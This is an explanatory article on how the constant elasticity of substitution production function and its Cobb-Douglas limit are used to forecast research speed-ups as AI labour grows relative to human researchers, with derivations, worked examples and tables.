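# How the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function models AI labour replacing human research labour

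## How growth models count research labour

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function is a formula that combines two or more inputs into one quantity of output. Economists who study artificial intelligence use it to estimate how much faster research would go if AI systems did a growing share of the work. The supply of AI labour is rising many times faster than the number of human researchers, so any forecast needs a rule for combining human and AI work into a single amount of research, and the CES function is the usual choice. It is part of a broader model of how research turns into technology.

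### From researchers to ideas

A production function gives the amount of output that follows from given amounts of input: so many loaves a day from so many bakers and ovens. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, treats ideas as one more good that labour can produce. More researchers produce more ideas, as more bakers produce more bread. Ideas differ from bread in that one person's use of an idea leaves it intact for everybody else, so every past discovery stays available to every researcher working today. The stock of existing ideas therefore counts as an input too. The result is the idea production function:

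dA/dt = delta R^lambda A^phi

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is its rate of increase. R is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers. Delta is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. In models of a whole economy, A stands for productivity in general. In models of AI research, it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By the paper's figures, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

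The exponent lambda sets how much the output of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. At lambda = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. Jones suggests a value below 1, because some researchers will duplicate one another's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and Jones and Williams include it in a growth model as a form of congestion.

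The exponent phi determines how past discoveries affect the next one. If phi is above zero, old ideas make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. If phi is below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder, like catching fish in a pond with a limited stock.

When phi is positive, each researcher finds more as A rises, but the growth rate of A can still fall. This growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is the usual measure of the pace of progress, and for a fixed number of researchers it is proportional to A^(phi - 1). It therefore falls as A rises whenever phi is below 1. With phi = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles each researcher's yearly discoveries but halves the growth rate.

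*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses lambda = 0.75 and a value equivalent to phi = -1.4, from estimates for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. An example with these values shows both kinds of diminishing returns. If 1,000 researchers raise A by 2 per cent a year, another 1,000 would lift growth to about 3.4 per cent rather than 4, since 2^0.75 is about 1.68. Once A has doubled, the original 1,000 researchers would raise A by less than 0.4 per cent a year, and it would take about 9,200 researchers to get back to 2 per cent.

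Growth models of the early 1990s set phi at exactly 1, which implied that a growing research workforce would make the economy grow faster and faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this. As Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, the number of Americans in research and development rose over the twentieth century while growth stayed near 2 per cent. Jones explained this with a phi below 1.

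Researchers still disagree about the value of phi. Almeida and colleagues cite one estimate of -2.1, by Bloom and co-authors, and another of 1.02 to 1.24, by Klüppel and Knott, who found no sign that ideas are running out. The higher range is hard to reconcile with a century of steady growth and rising research effort. Klüppel and Knott accept that research productivity has fallen, but they suspect the cause is how firms and universities organise research. Most models of AI research keep phi below 1.

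### AI labour in researcher equivalents

The idea production function is the same whether R comes from people or machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if all inputs pass through a single R, the historical record of human research can be a guide to what AI research would achieve. Using it this way assumes that human and AI effort act on the stock of technology in the same way, and it requires a common unit for both.

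Growth models measure research labour in units of one human researcher's work. Let H be the number of human researchers and N the amount of AI labour in the same units. N equals the number of copies of an AI system that the available computers can run, multiplied by the output of each copy relative to one human researcher. If a thousand copies each do half a researcher's work, N = 500.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the number of AI copies directly. They multiply inference compute (the computing power used to run trained models) by the quality of the algorithms, then divide by the computing power one copy needs. Each copy in their model is a perfect substitute for a human researcher, so the count needs no further correction. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so progress in AI can feed back into the supply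 of AI labour.

Cunningham and colleagues correct for quality by setting N = K C^gamma, where K is inference compute, C measures the model's capabilities and gamma sets how much capability counts relative to sheer numbers. They take C from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from the research group Epoch AI, and put gamma at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one extra point on the index is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more computing power. They warn that the estimate is out of date and draws on two studies that used different tasks and models.

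In a 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia processors in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those processors had doubled roughly every ten months for six years.

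MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that software improvements reduce the cost of running a model of given ability about tenfold a year. They also estimate that inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. They estimate that the human research workforce grows by at most 4 per cent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort, N, a little differently, by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. They define parity as the point where AI adds as much as doubling the human workforce would. Unlike copies times output per copy, this measure builds in an answer to how well AI substitutes for human labour, because it makes the two add up by definition. The substantive assumption is then that N grows in proportion to the number of copies, which they call reasonable while admitting that there is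 room for disagreement. Defining N as copies times output per copy keeps this doubt explicit, because ten times the copies means ten times N, and whether research effort grows as much is a separate question.

A speed-up is research effort, or the pace of progress, divided by its value at a stated baseline. At a given level of technology, the speed-up in pace equals the speed-up in effort raised to the power lambda. If lambda is 0.75, a hundredfold rise in effort makes progress about 30 times as fast.

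### If AI and human researchers were interchangeable

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of labour is to add them:

R = H + N

Whitfill and Wu use this rule for when an AI that can fully replace a human researcher arrives. Each researcher equivalent of AI labour adds the same amount, regardless of how many copies are already working or how few people work with them. The table gives the resulting speed-ups over human researchers working alone as N grows from a tenth of H to a thousand times H, with technology fixed at its starting level and lambda at 0.75.

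| AI labour (N) | Speed-up in research effort | Speed-up in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 H | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| H | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 H | 11 | 6 |
| 100 H | 101 | 32 |
| 1,000 H | 1,001 | 178 |

At first, AI labour adds little to research effort. When N is a tenth of H, increasing N by 10 per cent raises effort by less than 1 per cent. Once N is much larger than H, effort grows almost in proportion to N. In the bottom row of the table, removing all the human researchers would reduce effort by only 0.1 per cent. N increases 10,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, which would take just under three years if N grew 25-fold a year, or about eleven years if it doubled every ten months.

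The right-hand column depends on lambda staying at 0.75 across a thousandfold increase, and no one has observed research on that scale. A lambda of 0.75 may be too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes effect to a fall in average ability as the research profession expanded. Copies of a single AI model would not get worse as their number grew, so lambda for AI labour might be closer to 1.

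It may also be far too high. Researchers presumably start with the work that is easiest to split up, and what remains might be mostly experiments that have to run one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with a variant in which the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of effort. If that curve starts out as steep as the one for lambda = 0.75, the speed-up in the bottom row of the table falls from 178 to about 6.

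Even if lambda is settled, the sum H + N is open to doubt. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that treating research labour as a single stock makes quality and quantity freely exchangeable. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

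MacAskill and Moorhouse give another example of ability outweighing numbers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, beat "the world" in a game where four world-class players proposed moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The example is only suggestive, because voting may not be the best way to pool chess talent. If ability matters that much, though, counting copies will understate what a more capable model contributes.

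A more practical worry is that AI does some research tasks very well and others badly. Cunningham and colleagues collect evidence from 2025 and 2026. Models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but the same kind of model had a low pass rate on complex debugging problems. AI-generated ideas for AI research have received high ratings relative to human ones, but another study found weaknesses in both taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and execution.

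Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe a "jagged frontier" across the sciences, with AI tools that are strong at design, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and less impressive ones for coming up with questions. They regard human judgment as indispensable for some tasks, particularly where data are sparse. That is a strong claim about a fast-moving technology, but a weaker one is enough to cast doubt on the additive rule, namely that AI lags behind humans on some necessary part of the work at the time in question.

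If research consists of many necessary tasks and AI can perform only a share m of them, an extra AI copy's contribution depends on how much AI labour there already is. While AI labour is scarce, people and AI systems both work on the tasks AI can perform. An extra copy frees a person to move to the tasks AI cannot perform, so it adds as much as an extra human would. Once AI labour does all the work on the tasks it can perform, no people are left there to move, and further copies only add labour where it is already plentiful.

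In Tadepalli's model, research effort equals human labour plus AI labour (H + N) only if m, the share of tasks AI can perform, is at least N/(H + N). If m is lower, research effort is less than H + N. The required share is 9 per cent when N is a tenth of H, 50 per cent when N equals H, 91 per cent when N is ten times H, and 99.9 per cent when N is a thousand times H.

So the additive rule causes little error while AI labour is a small supplement, and it is correct if AI can do everything. Between those two points it can be badly wrong, and the large speed-ups in the table are the most exposed to this error. Modellers therefore want a formula in which AI labour can replace human labour well, badly or somewhere in between. The CES function does this with one adjustable exponent, rho, and one setting of rho gives a simple sum. Modellers can use the function to calculate how much more research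 we get if AI labour multiplies and human labour does not, whereas the additive rule, R = H + N, fixes the answer in advance.

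## The CES function and what rho measures

For AI labour N and human research labour H, the CES function is

R = [a N^rho + (1 - a) H^rho]^(1/rho)

The weight a is between 0 and 1. The substitution parameter rho can take any value up to 1 except zero, where 1/rho is undefined. As rho approaches zero, the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, R = N^a H^(1 - a).

To calculate R, we raise each input to the power rho, take the weighted average of the results, and raise that average to the power 1/rho. Suppose a is 0.5 and a laboratory has 400 units of AI labour and 100 human researchers. At rho = 0.5, we take the square roots of the inputs, which are 20 and 10. Their average is 15, and squaring it gives a research effort of 225. At rho = 1, R is the ordinary average of 400 and 100, which is 250. At rho = -1, R is 160.

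R always lies between N and H, and a lower rho brings it closer to the smaller of the two. If both inputs double, R doubles too. Any diminishing returns to the size of the whole research effort come from the exponent lambda, outside the CES function. At rho = 1 and a = 0.5, R is half of H + N. The half cancels out when calculating a speed-up, so the result is the same as under the additive rule.

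Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow made the function famous in a 1961 paper, *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency*, which used capital and labour as the inputs. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, uses archives to reconstruct how the four worked together on it. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, mentions earlier uses of the function by Dickinson in 1954 and by Solow and Swan in 1956.

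### From marginal products to sigma

The marginal product of an input is the extra research effort that one more unit of it produces. Differentiating R with respect to each input gives

dR/dN = a (R/N)^(1 - rho)

dR/dH = (1 - a) (R/H)^(1 - rho)

Dividing the first by the second removes R:

(dR/dN) / (dR/dH) = [a/(1 - a)] (H/N)^(1 - rho)

This ratio is the value of one more unit of AI labour, measured in human researchers. It is 1 when a = 0.5 and N = H. If AI labour then grows tenfold while the number of people stays the same, the ratio stays at 1 when rho is 1, but falls to 0.32 when rho is 0.5 and to 0.01 when rho is -1. So rho determines how quickly extra AI labour loses value relative to extra human labour as AI labour grows.

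Economists usually describe the same property through prices. Suppose a laboratory can buy AI labour at a price p_N per unit and human labour at p_H. It gets the most research for its budget when the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount, which happens when the ratio of marginal products equals p_N/p_H. Solving that condition for the input ratio gives

N/H = [a/(1 - a)]^sigma (p_H/p_N)^sigma, with sigma = 1/(1 - rho)

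If AI labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human labour, the laboratory raises N/H by about sigma per cent, where sigma is the elasticity of substitution. If the relative price of AI labour halves, N/H quadruples when sigma is 2 but rises by only 41 per cent when sigma is 0.5. The elasticity is called constant because sigma is the same whether AI labour is scarce or abundant.

The CES function assumes that the elasticity of substitution is constant. Trammell and Korinek caution that in real economies the elasticity between capital and labour might be high when labour is more abundant than capital and low otherwise. The same could be true of AI and human research labour if AI can perform only some research tasks.

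Multiplying the input ratio by the price ratio gives the laboratory's spending on AI relative to its spending on people:

(p_N N)/(p_H H) = [a/(1 - a)] (N/H)^rho

When rho is above zero, the two kinds of labour are gross substitutes, and AI takes a growing share of the budget as it becomes more plentiful. When rho is below zero, they are gross complements, and AI's share shrinks as it becomes more plentiful because its price falls by more than its quantity rises. Trammell and Korinek illustrate gross complements with food, which took a larger share of people's income when it was much scarcer. Their example of gross substitutes is factory goods and handmade goods, since people spent more of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful.

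For any rho below 1, more AI labour raises the marginal product of a human researcher, because R rises and H does not. AI can therefore be a gross substitute for human researchers and still make each of them more productive.

The table converts rho into sigma. Its last column shows how many human researchers one more unit of AI labour is worth when AI labour is ten times human labour and a is 0.5.

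| rho | sigma | Relationship | Value of one more unit of AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | perfect substitutes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | gross substitutes | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 0.10 |
| -0.2 | 0.83 | gross complements | 0.063 |
| -0.4 | 0.71 | gross complements | 0.040 |
| -0.5 | 0.67 | gross complements | 0.032 |
| -1 | 0.5 | gross complements | 0.010 |
| minus infinity | 0 | fixed proportions | 0 |

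All negative values of rho correspond to values of sigma between 0 and 1, so a small difference in sigma can have a large effect. Lowering sigma from 0.83 to 0.5 reduces the value of an extra unit of AI labour by a factor of more than six.

### Equal-output curves

An equal-output curve, or isoquant, joins all the combinations of inputs that produce the same research effort. With N on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, the curve for perfect substitutes is a straight line that meets both axes, because a laboratory can swap people for AI at a fixed rate until it uses only one of them. For Cobb-Douglas, the curve bends towards the origin and approaches both axes without touching them. The laboratory can replace nearly all its people, but replacing each person takes more AI labour than replacing the one before.

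When the inputs are used in fixed proportions, the curve is L-shaped. R equals the smaller of N and H, so extra units of the more plentiful input do not increase R. Trammell and Korinek give the examples of left and right shoes, and of bicycle frames and wheels, where the fixed ratio is one to two.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 1,000 units of AI labour, again with a = 0.5, and half the researchers leave. To maintain its research effort, the laboratory needs 1,500 units of AI labour if rho is 1, about 1,670 if rho is 0.5, and 2,000 if rho is 0. It needs about 2,900 if rho is -0.5, and no amount is enough if rho is -1.

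Sigma compares percentage changes, so measuring AI labour in thousands of units changes the shape of the drawn curve but not sigma. *Curvature and the Elasticity of Substitution* (de La Grandville, 1997) shows that sigma does not measure the curve's curvature in the mathematical sense.

### Signs and symbols

In 1961, Arrow and his co-authors wrote rho with the opposite sign from modern papers. The exponents in their formula are -rho and -1/rho, and their sigma is 1/(1 + rho). Putting rho = -0.5 from a modern paper into the 1961 formula gives a sigma of 2 instead of 0.67, which makes gross complements look like gross substitutes.

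Papers also differ in the letters they use. Some write theta for the exponent, but in Rutherford (1995), *Constant Elasticity of Substitution Functions*, theta is a share of cost and rho is the exponent. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, writes the exponent as phi, which already has another meaning in the idea production function.

Tadepalli uses sigma, as do Whitfill and Wu, and sigma means the same thing under either sign convention. The conversion is rho = 1 - 1/sigma, so the sigma of 0.61 in Tadepalli's calibration is a rho of about -0.64. Neither paper's sigma can go directly into the formula for N and H, because Tadepalli's measures substitution between research tasks, and Whitfill and Wu's measures substitution between computing power and research labour.

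### Rho, the weight and the productivity of AI

N already includes the output of each copy, so a more productive AI raises N without changing rho. The value of rho therefore does not indicate how good the AI is at research.

When N equals H, one more unit of AI labour is worth a/(1 - a) human researchers, so its relative value depends on the weight a and not on rho. With a = 0.1, it is worth one ninth of a researcher. N can still be measured in researcher equivalents if AI copies match people on the tasks used for the measurement and research as a whole depends only a little on those tasks.

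Raising a is therefore a poor way to represent better AI. With 1,000 researchers, 100 units of AI labour (N), a = 0.1 and rho = -0.5, research effort (R) is 676. If the AI copies become twice as productive, N rises to 200 and R rises to 792. Doubling a to 0.2 instead lowers R to 487, because a higher weight on AI labour moves R closer to N, the scarcer input.

Some versions of the function have no weights. Trammell and Korinek instead multiply each input by a productivity term before raising it to the power rho. When rho is not zero, the two forms are equivalent, because a N^rho equals (a^(1/rho) N)^rho. But a modeller who has already counted better AI as a larger N can easily count the same improvement twice by also raising the multiplier on N.

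### Choosing a baseline

Economists often call *a* the "share parameter" and read it as one input's share of total cost or total value. Cantore and Levine (2012) point out that it is not a share, because its value depends on the units of measurement.

Embrey demonstrates the problem with the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold, at $40 a gram, for each month of skilled labour, at $4,000 a month, so gold is half of the cost. If rho is 0.5, the weight on gold that fits these facts is 1/11 when he measures gold in grams and 100/101 when he measures it in tonnes. If rho is -0.5, the weight is 10/11 in grams and 1/101 in tonnes. The weight is one half in both units only in the Cobb-Douglas case.

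Measuring N and H in researcher equivalents gives them a common unit and removes some of the arbitrariness, but the meaning of the weight a still depends on rho. Suppose AI labour is a tenth of human labour today and a modeller sets a = 0.1. AI's share of research value is the fraction of total pay that would go to AI if every unit of labour earned its marginal product. This share is about 3 per cent at rho = 0.5, 10 per cent at rho = 0, 26 per cent at rho = -0.5 and 53 per cent at rho = -1. A modeller who varies rho without adjusting a therefore also changes AI's initial share of research value.

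The remedy is normalisation, which means writing every quantity as a multiple of its value at a chosen baseline:

R/R0 = [s (N/N0)^rho + (1 - s) (H/H0)^rho]^(1/rho)

N0, H0 and R0 are the baseline values, and s is AI's baseline share of research value. The left-hand side is the speed-up in research effort. Rutherford calls this equation the "calibrated share form" and recommends it for applied work because the ordinary weights are messy to calculate and easy to get wrong.

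Embrey credits the idea to de La Grandville's *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond* (1989), which used it to study how the elasticity of substitution affects economic growth. Klump, McAdam and Willman applied it to American data in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US* (2004).

Thöni (2015), in *A note on CES functions*, proposed another remedy, a version of the function whose weight is meant to keep its meaning as rho changes. Embrey objects that the new weight still equals the cost share only in special cases. Normalisation is less elegant because it needs more numbers, but a modeller can try to observe each one. For example, the share s could come from a laboratory's spending on AI and on salaries, if prices roughly reflect marginal products.

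With normalisation, the weight is AI's share at the baseline, and the share changes with the input ratio unless rho is zero. Without normalisation, the weight is AI's share only where N = H. Two models with the same rho and the same weight can therefore give different results.

Suppose both models have rho = -0.5 and a weight of 0.1, and both start with 1,000 researchers and 100 units of AI labour. The first uses the ordinary formula with these numbers, and the second uses the normalised formula with today as the baseline. AI labour then grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 units, while the number of researchers stays the same.

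- **First model:** research effort rises from 676 to 1,152, a speed-up of 1.70.
- **Second model:** the speed-up is [0.1 × 100^(-0.5) + 0.9]^(-2), or 1.21.

The first model predicts a gain of 70 per cent and the second a gain of 21 per cent. Both use the same rho, but AI's current share of research value is 26 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second. This baseline share can matter as much as rho, so a forecast that reports only rho is incomplete.

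Close to the baseline, output depends heavily on the share and hardly at all on rho. Nerlove describes a calculation by Nelson for 1947 to 1960, when the capital stock grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force. Lowering sigma from 1 to 0.5 changes the predicted annual growth rate by about 0.01 percentage points. Nelson concluded that the CES function adds little over short periods when inputs grow at similar rates. Nerlove replied that sigma may matter far more over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other. AI labour that grows 25-fold in a year is an extreme case of such unequal growth.

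### Research without AI

The first model implies that people can do no research without AI labour. With 1,000 people, research effort is 676 at the initial 100 units of AI labour, 277 at 10 units and 61 at one unit. It is odd that the initial figure is below 1,000, but this does not mean that the people would do better without the AI.

The same happens at any rho of zero or below because, as Trammell and Korinek note, output then requires a positive amount of both inputs. When rho is negative, N^rho grows without limit as N approaches zero, and raising the total to the power 1/rho brings R down to zero. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where rho is zero, R contains N as a factor, so zero AI labour gives zero research. Taken literally, the function implies that no research happened before AI existed.

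A modeller can partly avoid the region near zero. If AI already does some research at the baseline and the question is what happens when there is more of it, the modeller never has to apply the normalised function to a world without AI. But the modeller then can't use it to calculate how much faster research goes than it would with no AI, because the function puts research without AI at zero and the speed-up would mean dividing by that zero. The function is also hard to trust when AI labour is small but not zero, as the fall from 676 to 277 shows.

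A rho above zero avoids the absurdity, but it implies that research can go on without people as well as without AI. People did research before AI existed, but whether AI can do it without people is one of the main points in dispute. In a CES function, either both inputs are necessary or neither is, so no value of rho fits the view that people can do research without AI but AI cannot yet do it without people.

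The problem comes from treating AI labour as a separate input, when people used to do much of the research work that AI does and could do it again. A task-based version of the function avoids this by letting people do any task. In Tadepalli's model, research effort with no AI labour is H, even though the tasks themselves are gross complements.

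## How the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas as rho tends to zero

The Cobb-Douglas function, R = N^a H^(1 - a), is older than the CES function. Charles Cobb, a mathematician, and Paul Douglas, an economist, published it in 1928 to describe how capital and labour produce manufactured goods. It corresponds to rho = 0, where the CES formula is undefined.

At rho = 0, N^rho and H^rho both equal 1. The weights add up to 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the inputs are, and the exponent outside it is 1/0, which is undefined. Whitfill and Wu therefore define their CES function with a separate Cobb-Douglas formula for sigma = 1, where rho = 0.

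The CES formula is undefined at rho = 0, but it can be evaluated at values close to zero. With 400 units of AI labour, 100 researchers and a = 0.5, research effort is 204.9 at rho = 0.1, 200.5 at rho = 0.01 and 199.5 at rho = -0.01. As rho gets closer to zero, research effort approaches the Cobb-Douglas value, which is the square root of 400 × 100, or 200.

### The derivation

Taking logarithms turns the outer exponent into a division:

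ln R = ln[a N^rho + (1 - a) H^rho] / rho

As rho tends to zero, the top of this fraction tends to ln 1, which is 0, and the bottom also tends to 0. By L'Hôpital's rule, such a fraction has the same limit as the derivative of the top divided by the derivative of the bottom, provided that this second limit exists.

The derivatives here are with respect to rho, with N and H constant. Since N^rho is the same as e^(rho ln N), its derivative is N^rho ln N. The derivative of the top is therefore

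[a N^rho ln N + (1 - a) H^rho ln H] / [a N^rho + (1 - a) H^rho]

and the derivative of the bottom is 1. As rho tends to zero, every power of N and H tends to 1, and the denominator tends to a + (1 - a) = 1. What remains is

ln R → a ln N + (1 - a) ln H

Undoing the logarithm gives

R → N^a H^(1 - a)

The proof works only if the weights add up to 1. *Finite-Horizon Reversible Investment under Multi-Factor Dynamics* (2026), a paper on how firms time their investments, states the same condition for this limit. If the weights added up to 2, the numerator would tend to ln 2 instead of zero. Dividing it by rho would then make R tend to infinity as rho approached zero from above, and to zero as rho approached zero from below.

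Trammell and Korinek use a version of the function without weights, which implicitly gives each input a weight of 1. This version therefore approaches Cobb-Douglas only if the productivity multipliers change with rho. With both multipliers fixed at 1, the same 400 units of AI labour and 100 researchers would produce a research effort of about 2.5 × 10^32 at rho = 0.01.

### How close to zero is close enough

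Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, worked out how the function behaves near the limit. Let x stand for ln(N/H). Taking H outside the bracket gives

ln R = ln H + (1/rho) ln[1 + a(e^(rho x) - 1)]

For a small number u, e^u is close to 1 + u + u^2/2, and ln(1 + u) is close to u - u^2/2. Using both approximations and dropping every power of rho above the second turns the logarithm on the right into a rho x + (rho^2/2) a (1 - a) x^2. Dividing by rho and adding ln H gives

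ln R ≈ a ln N + (1 - a) ln H + (rho/2) a (1 - a) [ln(N/H)]^2

The first two terms are Cobb-Douglas, and Kmenta calls the third a "correction". It has a minus sign in his paper because he used the 1961 sign convention. The correction is zero when N equals H, since all CES functions with the same weight give the same output there. It grows with the square of the logarithm of the input ratio, so for the same rho, Cobb-Douglas may be a good approximation at one ratio and a poor one at another.

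Suppose a = 0.5, H = 1 and N = 1,000. Cobb-Douglas gives a research effort of 31.6. At rho = -0.2, the exact CES value is 10.4 and the expansion gives 9.6. At rho = -0.01, both are 29.8, about 6 per cent below Cobb-Douglas.

The next table shows how large N/H has to be before Cobb-Douglas overstates the exact CES value by 10 per cent and by a factor of two, again with a weight of 0.5.

| rho | N/H for a 10 per cent error | N/H for a twofold error |
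|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 3.5 | 34 |
| -0.2 | 7.1 | 220 |
| -0.1 | 16 | 1,900 |
| -0.01 | 6,200 | 17 billion |

If AI labour started equal to human labour and grew 25-fold a year, the ratio of AI to human labour would pass 220 in about 20 months. So at rho = -0.2, Cobb-Douglas might be a fair approximation for the first few months of a forecast but a poor one by the end of the second year.

Kmenta tested the expansion against the exact function for a range of values, using a weight of 4/9. With one input ten times the other, the expansion was off by less than 3 per cent at rho = -0.5, but by 6 or 12 per cent at rho = -1, depending on which input was scarce. The error is much larger at the ratios that matter for AI. At rho = -0.2 and a = 0.5, the expansion peaks when N is about 22,000 times H, and beyond that it implies that more AI labour reduces research. At a ratio of a million, the expansion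 gives 8.5, while the exact value is 23.6.

Kmenta wanted the expansion as a way to estimate the CES function, which was laborious to do directly in the 1960s. The expansion is linear in its coefficients, so a researcher could fit it by ordinary regression and test whether the coefficient on the squared term was zero. Kmenta tried this on American capital and labour data from 1947 to 1960. In the modern sign convention, he found a rho of -0.49 with a standard error of 0.44, so he could not reject Cobb-Douglas, even though the central estimate implied a sigma of 0.67.

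One reason is that the correction is small. At the growth rates in Nelson's calculation for the same period, a CES function with rho = -0.5 and a Cobb-Douglas function that agreed at the start would differ by only about 1 per cent after 13 years.

Corbo (1976), in *Second-Order Approximations for Estimating Production Functions*, found that another production function, in which the elasticity of substitution varies with the input ratio, has an expansion of exactly the same form as the CES function's. In most of Corbo's numerical trials, Kmenta's formula approximated that function better than it approximated the CES function. A researcher who finds a squared term in the data therefore has some evidence against Cobb-Douglas, but can't conclude that the elasticity is constant. Corbo also cites simulations by Maddala and Kadane, who generated data from a known CES function and found that Kmenta's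 method did not recover the elasticity of substitution reliably.

### Why the order of the limits matters

For any fixed rho below zero, N^rho shrinks towards zero as N grows, so research effort approaches (1 - a)^(1/rho) H and never exceeds it. For any fixed N, however, research effort approaches the Cobb-Douglas value as rho tends to zero. That value grows without limit as N grows, so a series of bounded functions approaches an unbounded one.

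The limits in rho and N do not commute, meaning that the limiting ratio of CES output to Cobb-Douglas output depends on which limit is taken first. If rho is fixed at any negative value, however close to zero, the ratio falls to zero as N grows without limit. If rho goes to zero first, the ratio is 1 for every N and stays at 1 as N grows.

The two results are compatible because the upper bound rises without limit as rho approaches zero. Cobb-Douglas is accurate for any given N if rho is close enough to zero, but no single negative rho is close enough for all N.

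At rho = -0.01 and a = 0.5, the bound is 2^100 times H, or about 10^30 times H. AI labour would have to be about 10^216 times human labour for research effort to reach even half of it, so a forecaster can safely ignore the bound. Whether human labour will hold research back in practice therefore depends on how far below zero rho is and how large N/H will become, not just on whether rho is negative.

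Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a different pair of inputs, research labour and computing power. It puts rho most likely between -0.2 and 0, and argues that values in this range give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to overstate how well Cobb-Douglas approximates CES across that range. With a weight of 0.5, the predictions for rho = -0.2 and rho = 0 already differ by a factor of three after a 1,000-fold increase in labour. After a 100,000-fold increase, the predicted gains in output are about 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. The claim is more reasonable for values nearer to zero.

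### Why modellers use Cobb-Douglas

Cobb-Douglas weights are easy to estimate from spending data, because each input's share of the research budget is constant and equal to its weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates them this way in a model that combines cognitive labour with physical labour and capital. In American data, labour accounts for around 70 per cent of research and development spending, so the paper gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7. This figure is rough because, as the paper notes, cognitive labour and human labour are not the same thing.

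A 1 per cent increase in AI labour N raises research effort R by about a per cent, where a is N's exponent. This holds whether AI labour is scarce or abundant. The logarithmic growth rate of R is a times that of N plus (1 - a) times that of human labour H. In the idea production function, R^lambda becomes N^(a lambda) H^((1 - a) lambda), so the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration can be written in terms of a sum of exponents.

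This simplicity comes from assuming that AI labour never becomes less important as it becomes abundant. Suppose AI and human labour start equal, AI labour grows 25-fold a year and the human workforce grows 4 per cent a year. With a = 0.5, research effort grows 5.1-fold every year under Cobb-Douglas. At rho = -0.2, it grows 4.0-fold in the first year, 2.5-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third.

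Under Cobb-Douglas, AI's share of research value cannot fall either. In the example with 1,000 units of AI labour and one of human labour, AI's share stays at 50 per cent under Cobb-Douglas but falls to 20 per cent at rho = -0.2.

When rho is zero, research effort also depends heavily on the weight a. If N rises a thousandfold and H stays the same, research effort doubles when a = 0.1, rises 32-fold when a = 0.5 and rises 500-fold when a = 0.9. Today's spending shares might be a poor guide to the right value of a, because they come from a period when AI did a small part of the work.

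Most importantly, Cobb-Douglas puts no upper limit on what a fixed human workforce can achieve with more AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, there is a limit whenever sigma is below 1 and some tasks can only be done by people. Tadepalli reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, which is a rho of -1 to about -0.5. Even the highest sigma in Tadepalli's own simulations, 0.83, gives a rho of about -0.2. These numbers rely on estimates for capital and labour in the wider economy, so they are weak evidence about research. But a modeller who accepts them cannot treat Cobb-Douglas as a harmless simplification once AI labour is hundreds of times as plentiful as human labour.

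Forethought notes the best defence of Cobb-Douglas, which is that it describes long-run economic growth well and that estimates of rho tend to be higher over longer periods. It cites Jones's 2003 hypothesis that when labour suddenly becomes plentiful, firms at first have too little capital to use it well, but over time invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks, so that rho would look close to zero almost at once.

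That is plausible if better methods can get around a scarce input. It is harder to apply to AI and human labour if some necessary research tasks still require a person, because reorganising the other work would not remove those tasks.

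## What each value of rho implies for the speed of research

Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of AI and human labour, N = H = 1, and a = 0.5. Research effort, R, is then 1 for every value of rho. If AI labour grows while human labour stays fixed, R is the speed-up in research effort. The table gives R for four sizes of AI labour.

| rho | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
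|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 |
| -0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 66 |
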